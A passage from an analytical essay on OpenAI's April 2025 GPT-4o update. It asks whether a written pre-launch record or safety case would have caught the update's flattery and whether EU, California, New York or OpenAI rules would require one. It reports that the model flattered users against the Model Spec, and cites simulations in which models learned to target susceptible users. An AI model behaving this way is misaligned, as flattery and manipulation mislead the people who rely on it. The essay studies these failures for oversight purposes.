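| Roll back if | Reviewers who do not know which model is which find the new one more flattering in at least 65 of 100 pairs of replies, or testers trace their unease to a breach of the Model Spec. |

OpenAI did not state the claim or the assumption in these words, but its reasoning depends on something like them. The last row uses the blind comparison suggested earlier. The 65 in that row is three standard errors above an even split. Staff could make that comparison before the launch or within a day after it.

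The table contains two kinds of objection, and another favourable mathematics score would resolve neither. The testers' unease is a reason to think that the claim is false. Without a sycophancy test, the good results may not support the claim, even if it is true.

Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which gaps matter by asking whether the decision-maker understands a point and whether the decision depends on it. The person approving the April update could reasonably have launched it without knowing exactly how fresher data altered the model, if the resulting behaviour was good. Not knowing why the testers were uneasy was a more serious gap, because their reasons could have shown that the behaviour was not good. Under Barrett and colleagues' method, the decision-maker would have to resolve such a gap, justify relying on someone else's judgement, or decline to launch.

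OpenAI could make such records more useful by adding a forecast. Suppose the person in charge gives each update a 5% chance of being withdrawn within a month. If OpenAI then withdraws 4 of the next 20 that quickly, the forecasts were probably too optimistic, because at least that many withdrawals would happen less than 2% of the time if the forecasts were right. At five major updates a year, this test would take four years. But each forecast would be useful immediately, because nobody could later misremember how confident they had been.

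### Would writing it have changed the decision?

The best reason to think so is that the table puts the good results next to the assumption they depend on. Someone who has to write that users' approval shows a model is good for them may notice that the claim is doubtful, especially after adding a reward signal based on that approval. The row for untested behaviour would also have made the testers' impressions harder to dismiss. Anyone who must sign the page also has a personal reason to ask for one more day and a hundred comparisons.

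There are also good reasons to think a record written before release would have changed nothing. OpenAI already knew that its testers and its measurements disagreed. The people who approved the launch would probably have written the record with the same confidence in A/B tests, and they could have described the testers' concern as a matter of taste. In August 2026, OpenAI recorded a worse self-harm score and launched anyway.

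The table above also reflects hindsight, giving sycophancy a row almost to itself because we now know what went wrong. In April 2025 a careful author might have listed a dozen untested behaviours, with sycophancy somewhere in the middle. The Model Spec's rule and earlier staff discussions should have moved it towards the top, but we can't be sure they would have.

A record alone probably would not have stopped the launch. It might well have led to a quick comparison of the two models, since that would have taken little effort and someone would have had to explain skipping it. It would also have helped after the launch, when OpenAI's staff took two days to be sure that something was wrong. With the recorded rollback conditions to refer to, they could have started looking for flattery on the first day and perhaps withdrawn the update before most of the weekend had passed.

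### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

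Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in and missed the main dangers. In a later speech, published by the UK Judiciary, he recalled that they had produced a large amount of paperwork in which they called the aircraft safe when it clearly was not.

OpenAI could make the same mistake with a one-page record. An author who already believes an update is minor may fill in every row without seriously asking whether it is. Such a record is worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions.

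*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. This creates a risk of bias, because people who have to argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's observation that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. That comparison is weak evidence against the method, since dangerous industries have more reason to adopt it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is also little empirical proof that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

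Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to Leveson and other critics. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but say some objections rest on false premises, including the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. For AI, however, that objection is often fair. In a 2026 paper with Feakins and Morgan, Habli criticises AI researchers for concentrating on arguments made at deployment, after a developer has made the important choices. They argue that a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash during tests.

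OpenAI could therefore have begun its record when someone proposed training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The record could have included the expected benefit, the risk that users would reward flattery, and a way to measure it. By launch day, staff would have had a record to check and less reason to defend a finished product.

Feakins and colleagues report a more general objection from Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation. He thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both views could be satisfied if one person wrote the case for launching and another wrote the case against it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case followed earlier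 advice from Leveson and tried to show that the system was not safe, which they found a powerful way to counter the original authors' bias.

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, according to a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He did not conclude that the armed forces should give up safety cases. His statement of December 2009 records that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

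### The cost of documenting frequent updates

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months on the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a total of almost 80 working days for one round of comments on one document. Reviewing five updates a year this thoroughly would take about 390 working days, and each review would last longer than the usual gap between updates.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly. The April update showed that developers can't assume a safety case for one version still applies after a change in training.

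The objection is much weaker if the record is a single page. If four people spend two hours each on it, five updates a year take 40 hours, or one person's working week. Most of the facts are already available by launch day, since someone must collect the test results before the decision. Buhl and colleagues suggest templates as another way to reduce the effort, and add that a company that already manages risk well has less extra work to do. But templates make it easier to give thoughtless answers, so the rows for doubts and untested behaviour should require a new explanation each time.

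### Would people still be candid?

A page that lists unexplained doubts and missing tests would interest anyone suing the company. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could later use a safety case to judge whether a developer had been negligent. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably advise staff to write as little as possible, or to describe every doubt so mildly that nobody could use it in court. The testers might then raise their concerns only in private, and the record would do more harm than good.

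Keeping no formal record does not offer much protection either, because staff still discuss their doubts in messages, and a court can demand those. A fragment of a Slack conversation may look worse than a page that also explains why the company went ahead and what it planned to do if it was wrong. A record can also show that a decision was careful even though it ended badly. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that this defence would work only partly, because their students knew the odds of the operation and still rated the doctor's decision lower when the patient died.

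Companies can also reduce the pressure by choosing who reads the document. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend a no-blame culture in which the organisation, not an individual, takes responsibility as the author. They also recommend that a developer who cannot publish all the evidence say that more exists and show it to trusted outsiders. Making the organisation responsible is slightly at odds with naming the person who decided. OpenAI could name the person in the internal version and publish only their role, so that colleagues know whom to ask and the company answers to the public.

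Postmortems have the same problem with candour. METR worried that a harsh report would make companies less willing to let investigators in, and OpenAI wrote its second post voluntarily. The pressure to be less candid is probably greater after a failure, when the harm is public and lawsuits are likely. Before a launch, staff can still act on their doubts, and can still hope the doubts are mistaken.

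### Listing failures that nobody has thought of

People who record their reasons before release can list only the dangers they have imagined, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A long list might even make them overconfident about the dangers it omits.

A company can prepare for a fault before release without knowing what it is. In April 2025 the testers could not say what was wrong with the model, but their unease was still information about it, and OpenAI could have recorded it in their own words. OpenAI could also set a general rollback condition in advance, such as withdrawing an update if complaints about its behaviour double within two days, whatever the complaints are about. That condition could catch flattery, rudeness or a fault that nobody has named yet, but not harm that users enjoy or do not recognise.

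Advance records are weakest against real surprises, but OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk.

### A record that fits the size of the change

Companies could write more for riskier changes. The difficulty is deciding in advance which changes are risky, since OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The length of the record should therefore depend on facts that anyone can check rather than on how large an effect the developer expects:

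| Change | Record before launch |
|---|---|
| A correction that does not alter the model or its general instructions | A release note and the name of the person who approved it |
| New training data, a new reward signal or a new personality | One page, with a blind comparison against the current version |
| A new frontier model, or one with new abilities that could cause severe harm | A full safety case, with outside review |

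When an expert tester has an unexplained doubt, someone outside the launch team should also read the record and write the case against releasing. The April update would have needed the one-page record because it used a new reward signal, and the outside reader because some testers were uneasy. This might have taken two or three days, a delay short enough to accept even if most such delays turned out to be unnecessary.

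OpenAI could not have recorded on 24 April that several changes had combined to weaken its primary reward signal, because it discovered this only through the failure and users' complaints about it. In a postmortem, a company can also describe what the harm was like and warn other developers about a cause nobody had suspected.

OpenAI cannot use a postmortem to prove what its staff believed before the launch. Readers have to trust its statements that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that the update had seemed subtle, and even an honest author might misremember. A record written before release would have shown how the testers worded their concern, who overruled them and what would have changed that person's mind. If OpenAI kept such records for every launch, including those that went well, it could also learn how often its testers are right.

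The second post is therefore a poor substitute for a record made before the launch, although it would have been useful alongside one. If OpenAI kept the testers' reports and the messages in which staff approved the April update, it could still supply part of what is missing by publishing them with names removed. Readers could then compare its explanation with what people wrote before they knew the outcome.

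## Would today's rules require a written case for such an update?

The rules in force in December 2026 probably do not require a company to write down its reasons before releasing an update like the one of April 2025, and none clearly does. European rules come closest, but they would apply only if sycophancy counts as one of the risks they cover, which is doubtful.

The main European text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law on advanced AI is *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI also has its own policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table shows how each would apply to a new version of a chatbot model that its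 developer considers a minor update but that turns out to flatter people.

| Rule | Does it cover a minor update? | Does it cover this kind of harm? | Must reasons be written before release? | Who may read them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | If the model's tendencies change materially (Measure 7.6) | Doubtful (Appendices 1.1 and 1.4) | Yes, if it covers the update and the harm (Measures 7.2 and 7.6) | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary (Measures 7.7 and 10.2) |
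| California's SB 53 | Only a "substantially modified" model (section 22757.12) | No (section 22757.11) | Only a summary of catastrophic risks | Anyone |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably not | Probably as in California | The public and a state regulator |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Only after an unexpected jump in capability (section 3.2) | No (section 2.3) | Yes, for launches it covers (sections 3.3 and 4.2) | Leaders and a board committee; staff and the public, in part (sections 5.1 and 5.2) |

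### The European Union's Model Report

Article 55 of the AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, places extra duties on the companies behind the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model, so the duties presumably apply to ChatGPT's current default model too. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way.

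A company that follows the Code writes a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. Measure 7.2, headed "Reasons for proceeding", requires:

- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether and how independent evaluators influenced the decision.

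Under Measure 7.3, the company adds to its report its test results, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Under Measure 7.1, it also adds the principles the model should follow and the model's system prompt. In a report on the April update, the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy would have appeared alongside the test results, and a careful reader could have noticed that none of the results covered it.

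This covers most of what a one-page record would have contained. Measure 7.2's clearest omission is disagreement among the company's own staff. The testers' doubts might still have appeared in the report as test results, because Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which fairly describes a vibe check. But a company only has to report results that help explain a systemic risk.

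### When an update needs a revised report

GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year when OpenAI launched the April update. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model broadly remains the same model from its first large training run onwards. A similar update today would therefore need at most a revised report.

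Measure 7.6 requires a company to revise its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (behavioral tendencies) through further post-training. The April update changed GPT-4o's propensities in this way. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the revised report before users get the new version.

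The company can send the report later than that, because Measure 7.7 gives it five business days after approving a revision to let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, read it. If OpenAI had approved a revised report on Thursday 24 April 2025, the AI Office might not have seen it until 1 May, when the rollback was complete or nearly complete. The Code also does not require a company to wait for the Office's approval. The report would have recorded OpenAI's reasons before the outcome was known, but it would not have given a regulator the chance to stop the launch.

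Whether a company has to revise its report depends on what it already suspects. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could have sincerely concluded that the model's tendencies had not changed materially. The testers' unease might have counted as reasonable grounds to think otherwise, but the Code does not specify how strong a suspicion must be. A company must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. At GPT-4o's rate of about five major updates a year, two or three could reach users between reports.

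OpenAI describes the duty more narrowly than the Code does. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company complies with the new laws, gives a material change in the model's *capabilities* as its example of a reason to revise a report (section 4). The example omits the model's propensities, which went wrong in April 2025. This is only an example, so the wording does not rule out a revision after a change in personality. The framework also mentions the release of an updated model as a possible reason to run lighter tests.

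### Is flattery "harmful manipulation"?

Every company that follows the Code must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. In Appendix 1.4, the European Commission describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Commission is particularly concerned about influence that builds up over several turns of a conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect.

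Parts of this fit the April update well. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, many of whom held long conversations with it, and it could use personal details from its memory to flatter them. Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows that a chatbot that endorses what people have done can make them more confident that they were right.

But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone has an aim. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted to distort anyone's beliefs, and the model flattered people without needing a malicious user to prompt it. The definition would fit better if the model had learned to pick out susceptible users and treat them differently, as the models in Williams and Carroll's simulations did. The drafters asked for the Code to be read in light of its purpose, which leaves some room for a broader interpretation. Even so, ordinary flattery caused by a training mistake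 probably falls outside this definition.

Sycophancy might also be covered as a risk to mental health. Appendix 1.1 includes public mental health among the examples that a company must draw on when it looks for further systemic risks. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, however, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Sycophancy is not, since Yang and colleagues found plenty of it in small open models. The capabilities requirement applies however many users a model has, even though Appendix 1.3 treats the number of users as a source of risk and a small model with few users arguably cannot affect the mental health of a whole population. A company would therefore have a reasonable argument for leaving sycophancy out. It would still have to describe in its report how it had looked for risks to public health, and the AI Office could ask why it had dismissed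 this one.

OpenAI's interpretation of harmful manipulation centres on political influence. In its governance framework, OpenAI gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than pre-release testing. That is sensible for influence operations, because the danger depends on who uses the model and what they do with its output, but much less convincing for flattery, which a developer can measure before launch.

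The published framework also seems to fall short of the Code. For each of the four named risks, a company must run tests (Measure 3.2), estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4) and define measurable levels of risk (Measure 4.1). OpenAI's framework describes such levels for three of the risks but not for manipulation, and says the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

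### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request some information whether or not sycophancy is a systemic risk. Under Article 53(1)(a), companies must keep technical documentation on all general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, this includes how the company tested the model and what it found. From those documents, the Commission could have established that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, but not necessarily why it launched the update anyway.

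The Code is also stricter about reports after serious harm. A company that suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to someone's death must report it within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. The company must also submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. If these rules had applied to the April update and it had seriously harmed a user in the EU, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to explain the harm afterwards than to justify the release beforehand.

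The Code's tenth recital recognises the weakness of relying on such explanations. It says companies cannot document serious incidents "only in retrospect", because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices a problem. It therefore calls for companies to keep track of that information from the start. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office was also discussing how data on models' real-world behaviour could complement tests before release.

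The public would see little of this. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of the documents that companies hand over. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets the company remove sensitive commercial information.

### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot be sure that the law would have covered the model.

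A covered company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The law does not define "substantially modified", so OpenAI could have argued that an update it expected to be subtle did not qualify, while a critic could have cited the new reward signal as evidence that it did.

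Readers would not have learned much about the April update from the report. According to ZwillGen, it includes the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a general framework that covers, among other things, how they consider such risks when deciding whether to release a model. None of this requires them to explain why they released a particular update despite doubts about its personality.

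The definition of catastrophic risk excludes sycophancy more decisively. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the threshold as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. In the earlier hypothetical example, a chatbot seriously harms 100,000 people, but the total would not count because each case would arise in a separate conversation.

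New York's legislature originally passed a different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes much of its text from California's law, including the definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York's law will probably treat an update like April's much as California's does.

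The main difference may be that the RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. That office might be able to clarify when an update is large enough to need a report, although the law is still about catastrophes.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer.

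### OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the kind of written review that the April update lacked, but for dangers other than sycophancy. For each launch it covers, staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is capable enough to be dangerous, they also write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then makes a recommendation and gives its reasons. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it.

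The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Sycophancy is measurable, but its known harms fall far below that level. They also tend to develop gradually, and a company can limit them by withdrawing the model.

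Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI dropped it on 15 April 2025, when recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its new criteria and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including through the Model Spec. The April update then broke the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy.

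Even with persuasion on the list, the April update would probably have escaped review, because section 3.2 covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a fine-tuned version of a model OpenAI has already judged below its "High" danger threshold will not ordinarily need more safety measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The exemption makes some sense for weapons, since a little extra training is unlikely to give a model expert knowledge of biology, but it makes no sense for personality, which is largely a product of that extra training.

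OpenAI treats doubt differently in the areas it tracks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. According to its governance framework, it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous without direct evidence because it could not rule out the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI also could not rule out that its testers had noticed something serious, but no rule required it to treat their doubts as a reason to wait.

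Under section 5.1, OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. Neither commitment covers an update to a chatbot's personality. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, but did not promise to record its reasons. Outsiders who wanted the reasons for such an update would have to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish, or on a legal demand such as the states' subpoena.
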